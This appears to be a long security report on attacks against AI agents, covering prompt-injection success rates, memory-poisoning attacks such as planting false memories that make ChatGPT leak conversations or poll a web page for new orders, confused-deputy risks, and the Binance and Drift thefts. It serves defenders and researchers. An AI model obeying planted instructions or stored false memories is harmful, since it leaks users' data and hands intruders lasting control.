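The case is still useful to defenders because the instructions came from a service the user had chosen, not from the strangers' emails and unknown websites that companies can warn an agent about. The connection had a valid certificate, but a certificate only proves who sent a response. It doesn't guarantee that the agent should follow the instructions in it. Before writing an injection for an agent, an intruder would most like to have a list of its instructions, limits and tools. If a state group took over a service that many agents consult, it could request the same information.

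### How often injections succeed

AI developers now test their agents against prompt injection and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The results depend heavily on what the agent is doing and how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 card, and in May it reported those from the card for Claude Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reported the coding result for Claude Fable 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

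| Model | Agent's work | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | Up to 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing | Rate per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them | VentureBeat |
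| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Various, indirect injection | Average over attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

The figures in this table can't be used to rank the models, because they come from different tests. The 57.1 percent for Opus 4.6 is the chance of at least one success in up to 200 tries, while the 0.5 percent for Opus 4.8 is for a single try in a different kind of work. The coding tests don't seem to have been equally hard either. The attack success rate was zero for Opus 4.6 but 2.09 percent for the newer Opus 4.8, which was tested alongside Fable 5 (0.41 percent). Better attacks are a more likely explanation than a weaker model, since the later test used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's defences.

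Fairer comparisons show progress. Without safeguards, the share of browsing attack attempts that succeeded fell from 50.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8, and to 5.9 percent for Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, had the best result recorded up to then on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic has since tested a successor, Mythos 5.1, so the newest agents may well resist attacks better than those in the table.

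The safeguards around Opus 4.8 account for the fall from 31.5 to 0.5 percent. A company that connects the same model to its own tools without equivalent protection may face a rate much closer to 31.5 percent.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injections worked about 75 times as often as direct attacks, which succeeded only about 0.05 percent of the time. These rates apply to OpenAI's test environments and the attacks it tried there, and are not estimates of how often real companies are breached. In April, OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 only on connectors and only against attacks it already knew. Strong results against known attacks are weak evidence that a model would resist new ones, which a state group has the resources to develop.

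A large number of test attacks can make an agent seem more thoroughly tested than it is. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, may collect thousands of successful injections that are really one attack repeated. Training agents on more attacks even left them easier to hijack. When a vendor advertises that its agent has withstood a million attacks, the buyer should ask how many of them were different.

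### What repeated attempts add

A state group can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 in a row all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent. At the 3.77 percent success rate that OpenAI measured, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be about 98 percent.

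Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be far off, as Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 show. If each attempt on the screen-operating agent had independently had a 17.8 percent chance of success, eight attempts would have given a 79 percent chance of at least one success. In the test, it took about 200 attempts to reach that level. Some situations are evidently much easier to attack than others, and once attacks have succeeded in the easy ones, further attempts are left with the hard ones.

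In the extreme case, a given injection always works on the agent at one company in 100 and never works at the other 99. Its average success rate is still 1 percent, but sending it 100 times to one randomly chosen company has only a 1 percent chance of getting the intruder in, because the repeats add nothing. The intruder would do better to send it to many companies, which suits criminals who will take any victim more than spies who want to get into one particular ministry.

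Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the intruder. People learn from failed attempts, so the fiftieth may be much better than the first. Many companies' agents run on the same few models, so a text that works on one agent may work on many others. An intruder who practises on a purchased copy of the model can make most of the failed attempts in private, and the target may see only the last few.

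Even weak detection helps a lot when an attack needs many tries, because the target can shut the intruder out after noticing a failure. In the earlier example, where each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, suppose the company has a 5 percent chance of noticing each failure and then shuts the intruder out for good. The intruder can continue after an attempt only if it fails unnoticed, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.95. The chance of succeeding within 100 tries then falls from 63 percent to about 17 percent. With only a 1 percent chance of noticing each failure, it falls to 44 percent. These detection rates are invented, and real intruders can come back under another name.

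Attackers will probably have to refine their text, so David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises companies to look for failed tool calls and to consider logging everything the model reads and produces. A log of only the agent's successful payments would miss the attackers' earlier attempts. But if the model ignores an injection and finishes its work, no tool call fails, and the company will notice the attempt only if it also examines the incoming text.

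### Whether anyone can fix it

Repeated attempts wouldn't matter if developers could eliminate prompt injection, but David C doubts they will ever do so as thoroughly as they did with SQL injection, because current language models have no built-in boundary between data and instructions. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in infinitely many ways. He advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

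Google's security staff largely agree. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem engineers can solve once and move on from. Google sells agents that read people's email, so it would have a strong reason to announce a fix if it had one.

The best reply is that a defence can be valuable without being complete. Companies have never eliminated phishing either, and they still let employees read email. Measured success rates have fallen a long way, and most businesses could tolerate an attack that works once in 10,000 tries. Attacks remain possible because models lack a hard boundary between data and instructions, but that doesn't establish how often they will work. David C's claim is also about current models, and a future design might enforce the boundary.

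Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, considers a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks "effectively worthless", because the attacker's job is to find the remaining 1 percent and one successful theft is enough. That is about right against a state group that can rehearse in private and wait for months, but too strong for a company that notices failed attempts and faces criminals who will move on to an easier target.

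David C recommends using ordinary software rules, which don't depend on the model's judgement, to limit what an agent can do, and reducing its privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The purchasing agent could then still read a stranger's invoice, check it for obvious errors and queue it, but it couldn't open other suppliers' contracts or approve the payment while doing so. If a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may not be a good use for a language model. He also expects many companies to learn this late, as happened with SQL injection. That attack was described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches before safer defaults became normal.

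## How could a hijacked agent stay under an intruder's influence?

EchoLeak would have given an attacker some documents but no lasting access. Much of the information a spy wants doesn't exist yet at the time of the first intrusion. A government that wants to know a company's position in next spring's negotiations, for example, needs access next spring. The obvious way to keep access through an AI agent is to leave text where the agent will read it again.

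The BRICKSTORM intrusions, which went undetected for 393 days on average, show how hard spies will work to stay inside a network. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to UNC5221 and related groups with suspected links to China. The victims included American legal, software, outsourcing and technology firms. The intruders often read the email of a few chosen people, such as system administrators and those working on matters of economic interest to China. They typically worked through one infected device and kept two or more others as backups. At one victim, they planted a new copy of the malware after the investigation had begun and set it to stay inactive until a date months away. CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reports that the campaign hit dozens of organisations and goes back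 at least three years.

None of this involved AI agents, but text planted in an agent would have to survive months of normal use, and preferably an investigation, to be as useful to a spy.

### Stored documents and saved memories

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of persistence by what brings the planted text back. In "retrieval-dependent" persistence, the text sits in stored material, such as an email archive or a calendar, until a search by the agent returns it. The intruder has to hope that somebody asks a question that makes the text seem relevant. They put EchoLeak in this group.

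In "retrieval-independent" persistence, the intruder's text gets into the agent's long-term memory, such as the saved memories in ChatGPT. The software then adds it to every later session, whatever the subject. Text planted in the instruction files that coding assistants load at startup can have the same effect.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that would fit the purchasing agent. An email falsely suggests that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without a memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the request as a preference might leak every later invoice too, even if the email is deleted.

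In practice, the two forms overlap. ChatGPT shows the model all of a user's saved memories, but many other systems save more than they can show the model at once, so they search for the few entries that seem relevant to each task. A false memory in one of those systems may rarely be retrieved, and the intruder again depends on someone asking the right question.

### The 2024 attacks on ChatGPT's memory

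In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a website or document could plant false memories in ChatGPT's new memory feature. OpenAI closed the report, treating it as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In June, Rehberger sent a fuller demonstration against the Mac app. After the user opened a malicious page once, a planted memory made ChatGPT send the attacker everything the user typed and every answer in all later conversations. Rehberger describes both reports in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

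That September, OpenAI released a fix, but it blocked only the route used to send the data out. Websites and documents could still plant memories, so Embrace The Red advised users to review their stored memories regularly or turn the feature off.

The security firm Tenable contacted OpenAI about a related flaw in December 2024. ChatGPT used a second model to read web pages, and that model couldn't see the user's memories, presumably to limit this kind of attack. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* explains that instructions on a page could still reach the main model through the second one. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable wrote the advisory.

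Blocking the route by which data could leave was a sensible first step, but it doesn't help when the planted memory is meant to change what the agent does, for example by making a purchasing agent less suspicious of one supplier.

### What researchers found in 2026

ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, but its memory was still open to this kind of attack in 2026. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 700 pairs, each made up of an everyday document, such as a news article or legal filing, and a false memory for the model to save. The attacker controlled only the document and had no access to the memory or later conversations. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 percent of the false memories about a user's preferences and beliefs, and 91.5 percent of those meant to change how an agent used its tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6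 saved 64.2 percent and 6.5 percent, respectively.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public services. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory 24 times, and the Chinese assistant Kimi did so 22 times. Claude looks much worse here than in the main test because the researchers picked attacks that had already succeeded. These trials show that the weakness exists in real products, but they are weak evidence of how often a new attempt would work.

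A saved false memory affects a later task only if it is retrieved and the model acts on it. In tests where a separate program chose the relevant memories, the false one was retrieved in 94 to 98 percent of agent tasks on a related subject, but in only 13 to 18 percent of unrelated tasks. Once it was retrieved in a related task, the model acted on it 60 to 89 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. With this setup, the false memory had a 5.5 percent chance of being saved, a 94 percent chance of being retrieved and a 60 percent chance of affecting the result, or about a 3 percent chance overall. Across the six models, the reported overall success rates for related agent tasks ranged from 3 to 66 percent.

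An intruder therefore needs to predict roughly what the agent will work on. This is easy for a purchasing agent, which will certainly see more invoices, and harder for a consultant's personal assistant.

Stricter standing instructions helped some models much more than others. Under one set, which the researchers refined by automated testing, Kimi saved 6.2 percent of the false preferences and beliefs, down from 95 percent. That share rose to 64.6 percent when the researchers let the attack adapt to the instructions. Claude and Gemini saved none under the same instructions, even when the attack adapted.

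Yang and colleagues tracked the effects of planted text for longer. They gave agents 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, added one malicious text to something the agent read, and did not interfere again. They tested five open-source memory systems, first with an untuned text and then with one that another model had tuned for each system. In a harder version, the agent switched between kinds of work and already had about 50 ordinary conversations in its memory. The table gives the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

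| Memory system | Plain text | Tuned text | Mixed work, memory already full of ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

The last column is probably closest to an agent that has been in use for a while. As an agent accumulates ordinary memories, it tends to retrieve the planted one less often. But low rates per task can understate the risk, because a spy who needs one particular file could succeed if the agent obeys just once. With Memora, the agent obeyed the planted text in only 5.3 percent of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45 percent of the sequences.

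These tests provide little evidence of how long planted text would last in days or months. The longest sequences had 60 sessions, which a purchasing agent might get through in a day. In the tests on mixed work without the earlier conversations, the text's influence weakened over later sessions in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, which always keeps a core set of memories in context, it stayed at around 15 percent. Nobody has shown a planted memory lasting in a working agent for anything close to BRICKSTORM's 393 days.

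Some earlier research deserves more scepticism. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026), well-known attacks on agents' memories impractically assume that the attacker can already get at the memory store or the user's account. An intruder with that much access would have simpler options anyway. The objection doesn't apply to Pulipaka's or Yang's tests, in which the attacker controls only something the agent reads. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 50 percent for six kinds of memory poisoning against two agents, and concludes that existing defences against prompt injection don't deal with the problem. One reason is that agents retrieve saved entries without checking where they came from.

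Outside the laboratory, marketers are best known for planting memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different attempts to plant memories by 31 companies, all legitimate businesses. Most of the companies had put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. Clicking it opened the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled request that included an instruction to favour the company in future answers. Microsoft didn't count how many memories changed, and it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour that people had reported in Copilot.

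None of the state espionage campaigns that Anthropic and Google have described involved a poisoned memory. The marketers used free, ready-made tools, so a lack of skill probably isn't holding state groups back. They may find malware on an unmonitored device more dependable.

### Sending new orders

A planted memory contains only what the intruder thought of when writing it. A spy's interests change over a year, so the spy will want to give the agent new orders, which security people call command and control. According to Brodt and colleagues, this requires both persistence and an agent that fetches content from outside. Persistence keeps the agent looking for orders after the session ends, and fetching outside content lets new orders reach it.

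Rehberger demonstrated the combination against ChatGPT in October 2024 by planting a memory that made it keep checking a public web page for updated instructions. In January 2026, researchers did something similar to Microsoft Copilot, although their control lasted only for one session. These were the only two of the 36 cases Brodt and colleagues reviewed that achieved remote control through prompts alone. In several others, researchers used the agent to run conventional malware and controlled the computer through that. Defenders then have to clean an ordinary infected machine, and clearing the agent's memory won't remove the malware.

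A defender needs to remove only one of the two conditions, and the better choice depends on the agent's job. The purchasing agent has to read suppliers' emails, so the company can't cut it off from outside content. But it may not need to write its own notes. Most of what it has to remember, such as agreed prices and delivery dates, could go into a database with fixed fields that ordinary software checks. This is harder for the consultant's assistant because much of its value comes from remembering preferences. Its owner might do better to limit which websites it can open, although it would still have to read email.

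Defenders can also keep the memory and restrict what goes into it, though Brodt and colleagues describe drawbacks. Asking a person to approve each new memory interrupts their work, and people sometimes approve the wrong thing. Wiping the memory regularly limits how long an attack can last, but it also erases information the agent should keep. Filters that check stored content don't interrupt users, but someone has to keep updating them as attackers change their wording. Approval seems best for a purchasing agent, which should rarely need a new standing rule.

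Breaking the link doesn't make the agent safe. If the intruder's original orders are still in its memory, the agent can keep leaking invoices without receiving new ones. An agent without a memory can still be hijacked by the next malicious email.

### Investigating and cleaning an agent

After an ordinary break-in, a company changes passwords and reinstalls infected machines. A new password locks out an intruder who was signing in with the old one, but it doesn't affect a planted memory, because the intruder doesn't need to sign in and the agent keeps using its own valid credentials. Reinstalling a laptop doesn't help either if the memory belongs to an online account, since the agent will load it again on the clean machine. Similarly, BRICKSTORM lasted partly because it sat out of reach of companies' security tools and, as Kutscher notes, survived standard clean-up as well as reboots. Companies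 could overlook an agent's memory just as easily if it isn't on their clean-up list.

Investigators can check an agent's saved memories more easily than they could trace BRICKSTORM, which left little evidence on devices with limited storage. Reading a list of memories takes no technical skill, and ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot both let users view and delete individual entries.

Telling which entries are false is harder. A good fake looks like a normal preference, and a reviewer of the purchasing agent's notes may not know whether the finance department really asked for copies of invoices. The reviewer needs to know when the agent saved each note and what it was reading at the time. The visible list may also be incomplete. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Graphiti had stored the malicious text word for word, but its search returned only extracted facts that omitted it. Investigators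 therefore need to examine what the system has stored as well as what it shows the agent.

Yang and colleagues found the planted entries by comparing copies of the agent's memory from before and after the session in which it read the text. A company that keeps dated copies could do the same. In the BRICKSTORM investigations, Yoder and colleagues found malware in old backups after the intruders had removed it from the systems themselves.

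Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because an agent that acts on a planted memory may save a record of what it did, which then serves as a precedent. With the plain text, 18 to 40 percent of the later sessions in which the malicious text came up included a copy the agent had made after the original, depending on the memory system. Restoring a version of the memory from before the attack is safer than deleting entries one by one, although the agent loses everything useful it has learned since. The company also has to find and remove the email or document that contained the text, or the agent may read it and save it again.

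Microsoft advises security teams to trace a false memory by searching email, chat messages and click records for links that open an assistant with memory instructions filled in. But its own search tool covers at most 30 days of raw records, and espionage intrusions often go unnoticed for much longer. The record of the click will probably be gone by the time anyone looks. The false memory could then be the oldest evidence left, so investigators should copy it before deleting it.

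A model update may stop a planted text from working, but it isn't a reliable defense. The text in Rehberger's first demonstration stopped working in July 2024, and he found a replacement. Texts that Yang and colleagues tuned against GPT-5.6 Luna also worked on three other models. An update can also make a model better at refusing to save false memories without making it ignore those it already has. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved few of the false memories meant to change an agent's actions, but when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it one during a related task, it acted on the memory 60 percent of the time. A company that switches to a more resistant model should therefore check the old agent's memory before copying it to the new one.

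## Can intruders use a company's own agent against it?

An agent will treat requests from an employee's computer as the employee's own, so an intruder who already controls that computer may not need to plant text for the agent to find. State groups have long used victims' ordinary software in their attacks. The theft from Binance in October 2026 suggests they have begun to do the same with AI tools, although Binance has published very little about what its tool did.

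### Volt Typhoon and built-in software

The standard example of living off the land is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that breaks into American infrastructure. The fullest official account is a February 2024 advisory from CISA, the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies. The agencies had confirmed intrusions at several organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. Some were in Guam, a Pacific island with large US military bases. The group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The choice of victims didn't fit ordinary espionage, and the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services during a crisis or war with the United States. China has denied involvement.

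Volt Typhoon usually got in through flaws in internet-facing devices, such as the equipment employees use to connect from home. It then looked for administrators' passwords and worked by hand with programs already on the victim's computers. Administrators use these programs every day to list accounts, copy files and open sessions on other machines. At one water utility, the group signed in with an administrator's credentials and moved between important servers over nine months. The agencies suspected that the group sometimes avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a sign-in might have set off an alert.

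Scanning for malware doesn't help when intruders use genuine programs, and a company can't delete those programs because its own administrators need them. The company has to judge behaviour instead, by checking who ran a program, when and on which machine, but many organisations don't record enough to do this.

Even with good records, it is hard to tell an intruder's use of a built-in program from an administrator's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that administrators run one such program 10,000 times a month and an intruder runs it ten times. An alarm that catches 90 percent of the intruder's uses and wrongly flags 1 percent of the administrators' will produce about 109 alerts, of which nine are real. A security team could manage that many for one program, but there are dozens of such programs, and someone who has just dismissed eleven false alarms may well dismiss the next alert even if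 it is real.

### What an agent gives an intruder

An enterprise agent has the qualities that made those programs useful to Volt Typhoon. The company installed it, the security team approved it, and it opens files and queries databases all day. Suppose an intruder takes over a junior buyer's laptop and asks the purchasing agent for every contract due for renewal. The request appears to come from a known employee, and the contract archive logs another visit by an agent that routinely reads contracts.

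An agent can be more useful to an intruder than a built-in program because it may have broader permissions. An ordinary program normally runs with the rights of the account that started it. If the buyer can't open the contract archive, a file-copying program on the buyer's laptop can't either, which is why Volt Typhoon put so much effort into getting administrators' passwords. But an agent often signs in to other systems with its own account, and the company may have given that account access to everything any of the agent's users could need. The intruder can then ask the agent for things that would otherwise require stealing a second password.

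This makes an agent a possible route for lateral movement, the spread from a first compromised machine to others. Suppose 40 employees use the purchasing agent, but only two of them can open the contract archive directly. If each employee has an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing control of their computer to an intruder, the chance that an intruder gets at least one of the two computers with direct access is about 2 percent. If the agent opens the archive for anyone who asks, an intruder can reach it from any of the 40 computers, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 percent. Real compromises aren't independent, and an intruder on a computer without direct access might never think of asking the agent, but the archive's security still depends on everyone who can use the agent.

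An agent can also spare the intruder some research. Volt Typhoon studied its victims' networks and staff at length before and after breaking in. An agent connected to a company's internal documents may be able to explain in plain language who looks after which system.

In some ways an agent is a worse tool for a spy than the software Volt Typhoon used. It can refuse, misunderstand or make mistakes, as Claude did when it gave its Chinese operators credentials that didn't work. Defenders can also interpret requests to an agent more easily than typed commands. A command that lists accounts looks the same whoever types it, but any colleague would find it odd for a buyer to ask a purchasing agent about the payroll server. This helps only if the company keeps a record of the requests as well as the agent's actions. Normal activity is also harder to define for an agent than for a nightly backup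 program, because an agent's work depends on what people ask it to do.

### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy named the underlying fault the "confused deputy" in a short 1988 paper about an incident at the computer company Tymshare. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that turns code into a form the computer can run, permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell the compiler where to save debugging information. One user named a file in the protected directory that happened to contain the company's billing records, and the compiler overwrote them.

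The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. The compiler was acting for both Tymshare and the user, and could not keep track of whose authority it was using for which file. Hardy proposed attaching permission to the request. A user would give the compiler a "capability", which names a file and also carries the right to use it. The user had no such right to the billing file, and so would have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

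With an agent, this confusion can arise in two ways. An employee may ask for something that the agent is allowed to do but the employee isn't. Microsoft 365 Copilot largely avoids this because it searches only what the person asking is allowed to open. The agent may also read an outsider's text and act on it with the employee's rights, as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

Hardy's remedy suits the first gap better than the second. A company can use ordinary software to check which employee is asking and limit the agent accordingly. Attaching permissions to a sentence in an email is much harder, so David C advises lowering the agent's privileges while it handles an outsider's text.

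The first gap matters most when an intruder already controls an employee's computer. If the agent has only the employee's permissions, it may save the intruder time but gives them no new access. If the agent has broader permissions and doesn't check who is asking, the intruder can use those permissions too. The public accounts of the Binance theft don't establish which was true of Binance's tool.

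### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Within hours, Binance published a *Security Incident Update* in which it blamed a compromised laptop belonging to an engineer who ran its systems. It followed up with a long post on X on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) is the fullest retelling of that post and uses Binance's names for the three employees involved, Engineers A, B and C.

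Engineer A worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold and send cryptocurrency. In June, A clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that Mac developers use to install other software. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) reports that A had been trying to install a popular AI coding tool. The headline overstates the connection, because Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed A's credentials, and the theft still needed several more steps. But the hackers had already learned what A's job was and who A's colleagues were.

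In September, someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B, who was looking for a new job, through a genuine job-hunting site. The supposed employer interviewed B more than once, including in a virtual meeting with its "CEO", and an interviewer shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win B's trust. B then downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer. It contained malware that B's security software didn't recognise. The malware replaced part of a legitimate development tool and received commands from the hackers' server.

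Muncaster writes that on 20 October the hackers accessed Binance's AI tool through B's computer and used it to compromise the computers of Engineer A, for the second time, and Engineer C, who also worked on wallets. On A's computer, they found a token that gave them permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.

Nine days later, between 17:15 and 19:56, the hackers logged on to C's computer, used the credentials they had stolen from A, deployed a container and ran a malicious script. The first transfers left at 20:05 UTC. Within four minutes, five of Binance's internet-connected wallets had sent the hackers 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. Transfers of other currencies, including bitcoin, followed.

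The hackers don't seem to have stolen the private keys that control the wallets. Binance found no evidence of a leak, and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the script targeted the service that signs transactions. If so, the costliest confused deputy in the case was probably that service, an ordinary piece of software that used its authority to move billions of dollars for hackers who had no such authority.

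The transfers continued for nearly four hours, with the last going out at 23:56 UTC, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Suspending withdrawals couldn't stop all of them, so Binance staff had to devise procedures for revoking the hackers' authorisations while the theft was under way. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) cautions that freezing assets doesn't return the money to customers. Binance has promised to cover customers' losses itself.

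The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, so this counts as a state operation. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) quotes Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, rejecting the accusation as a "grave political provocation". *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) reports that several blockchain investigation firms also pointed to TraderTraitor. Their support is stronger evidence than it would be in most attributions, because cryptocurrency transactions are public and rival firms can trace the same money. The group also stole $1.5 billion from another exchange, ByBit, in 2025. North Korea's unsupported denial does little to weaken this evidence, although outsiders can't examine whatever private evidence the FBI has.

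Binance's account of the hackers' preparations goes back to June, but Sabin reports that TRM Labs, one of the blockchain firms, concluded they began only 36 hours before the theft. TRM Labs tracks activity on blockchains, so it presumably saw the hackers setting up to receive the money but not the months they spent targeting Binance's engineers.

### What Binance hasn't disclosed

None of the published accounts identifies the AI tool. It could be a commercial product or one Binance built, and "AI tool" could mean an agent that operates other systems or a chatbot that searches documents. The accounts also leave out what the tool could access, whether it used its own credentials or those of the person asking, and what the hackers asked it to do.

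It is also not publicly known whether prompt injection played any part. The hackers controlled B's computer, so they could have typed requests into the tool as B without hiding instructions in a document. They may not have needed prompt injection, but they could still have used it.

Binance's post lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' techniques, which could mean that they altered the tool or only that they used it without permission. The Korea Herald describes the tool as a springboard towards the deployment token. AsiaOne reports that the hackers used B's computer "plus an internal AI tool", but doesn't specify how much each contributed.

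Several explanations fit these facts. The hackers may have learned something useful from the tool, such as where A and C kept their work, and then broken into the two computers by ordinary means. The tool may have had access to those computers when B did not, in which case it was a confused deputy. Or the hackers may have tampered with something the tool shared among its users, so that A and C received it during normal work. A company learning from the incident would restrict what the tool reveals in the first case, check who is making the request in the second, and protect the tool like any other important software in the third.

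Investigators may not be able to settle this either. Sabin reports that Richard Teng, Binance's co-CEO, described a "self-destruct mechanism" that erased the hackers' tools and traces as they went. If the AI tool's records were on a system the hackers controlled, those records may have been erased too. If the tool used an outside AI provider, any copy the provider kept would probably have survived.

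In its first statement, Binance promised a detailed technical post-mortem once it had verified the facts. The post of 3 November was an initial report, which Makhana Mornings describes as subject to further investigation and independent review. On 24 November, *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reported that the exchange had hired the security firms Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains. No independent post-mortem appears to have come out by early December. The three firms' job is to review Binance's security procedures, not to publish an account of the theft, so their finished work might not answer the questions about the AI tool.

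### How much the AI tool mattered

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the only new thing about the theft was that the victim had AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and concludes that "None of it required a model". Cybore sells software for spotting suspicious behaviour on Zoom calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in fake interviews, but Binance's account supports his claim. Hackers were doing all of these things before companies had AI tools to misuse.

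Some coverage gives the tool a much larger role. The Jerusalem Post's headline says North Korea turned Binance's AI "into a weapon", and Constantin's article opens by saying the hackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets. Further down, the article says the tool only helped the hackers get into two developers' systems, and that they still needed stolen credentials, a deployed container and another nine days to reach the money.

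A better argument for the tool's importance is that it made the spread possible. Binance had shut the hackers out of A's computer in June. As far as Binance's account shows, they had no access to anyone on the wallet team for the next four months. Then, on 20 October alone, they gained access to two wallet engineers' machines. They needed both for the theft, A's for the token and C's to launch the attack. Without those machines, they might not have been able to use their access to B's computer to steal anything.

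A remark by Binance's other co-CEO, Yi He, lends this some support. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that Yi He said the exchange had loosened some staff permissions while adopting AI during the year and would tighten them again, but it doesn't connect those permissions with the events of 20 October. Binance also rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls afterwards, which would make sense if the controls had failed. But it rebuilt the wallet system and replaced devices too, as any company would after losing $6 billion, so the rebuilding is weak evidence.

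The hackers might have succeeded without the tool. They had malware on a computer inside Binance that the company's security software couldn't detect, they knew whom to target, and they were patient. Volt Typhoon spread from similar footholds using built-in programs, and TraderTraitor carried out the ByBit theft without any known help from a victim's AI. The tool most likely made the spread faster or quieter. It could have been indispensable if A's and C's machines were otherwise well isolated from B's, but only Binance could know whether they were.

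Segal's reading also conflicts with the argument about spread less than it seems to. If the tool got the hackers into two computers because it had access that B lacked, its permissions were the cause, and an older administration program with the same permissions would have served them equally well. But companies have decades of experience in restricting administration programs, while they are still deciding how much access to give AI tools. Many are erring on the side of too much access because a tool that can't reach anything isn't much use.

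Segal raises another problem, unrelated to models. An employee who suspects that an interview exercise was malicious has to admit to job-hunting on a company laptop in order to report it. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance. A simple proposed fix is for companies to announce in advance that they won't punish anyone for reporting this kind of mistake. Segal also recommends running unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can throw away, which would have kept B's assignment away from the AI tool.

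### The Drift token theft

In August 2025, thieves used an AI agent's access to hundreds of companies without using the agent itself. The agent, Drift, is owned by the software company Salesloft, and businesses put it on their websites to chat with potential customers. Many of them had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, so that it could look people up and save information from its chats. To do this, Drift held OAuth tokens, credentials that let one online service act inside another without a password.

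According to Google, the thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export data from companies' Salesforce accounts from at least 8 to 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services. Google counted more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. Confirmed victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. The thieves also read email in a very small number of Google accounts connected to Drift. Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, found that the thieves had been in Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

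The thieves took Drift's credentials and posed as it. Salesforce received requests with a valid token from an application that the customer had approved. Defences against prompt injection wouldn't have helped, because nobody had to deceive a model. Drift wasn't a confused deputy either, because the thieves didn't ask it to do anything. They were living off the land much as Volt Typhoon had, except that they used a trusted connection between two online services instead of a program on the victim's computer.

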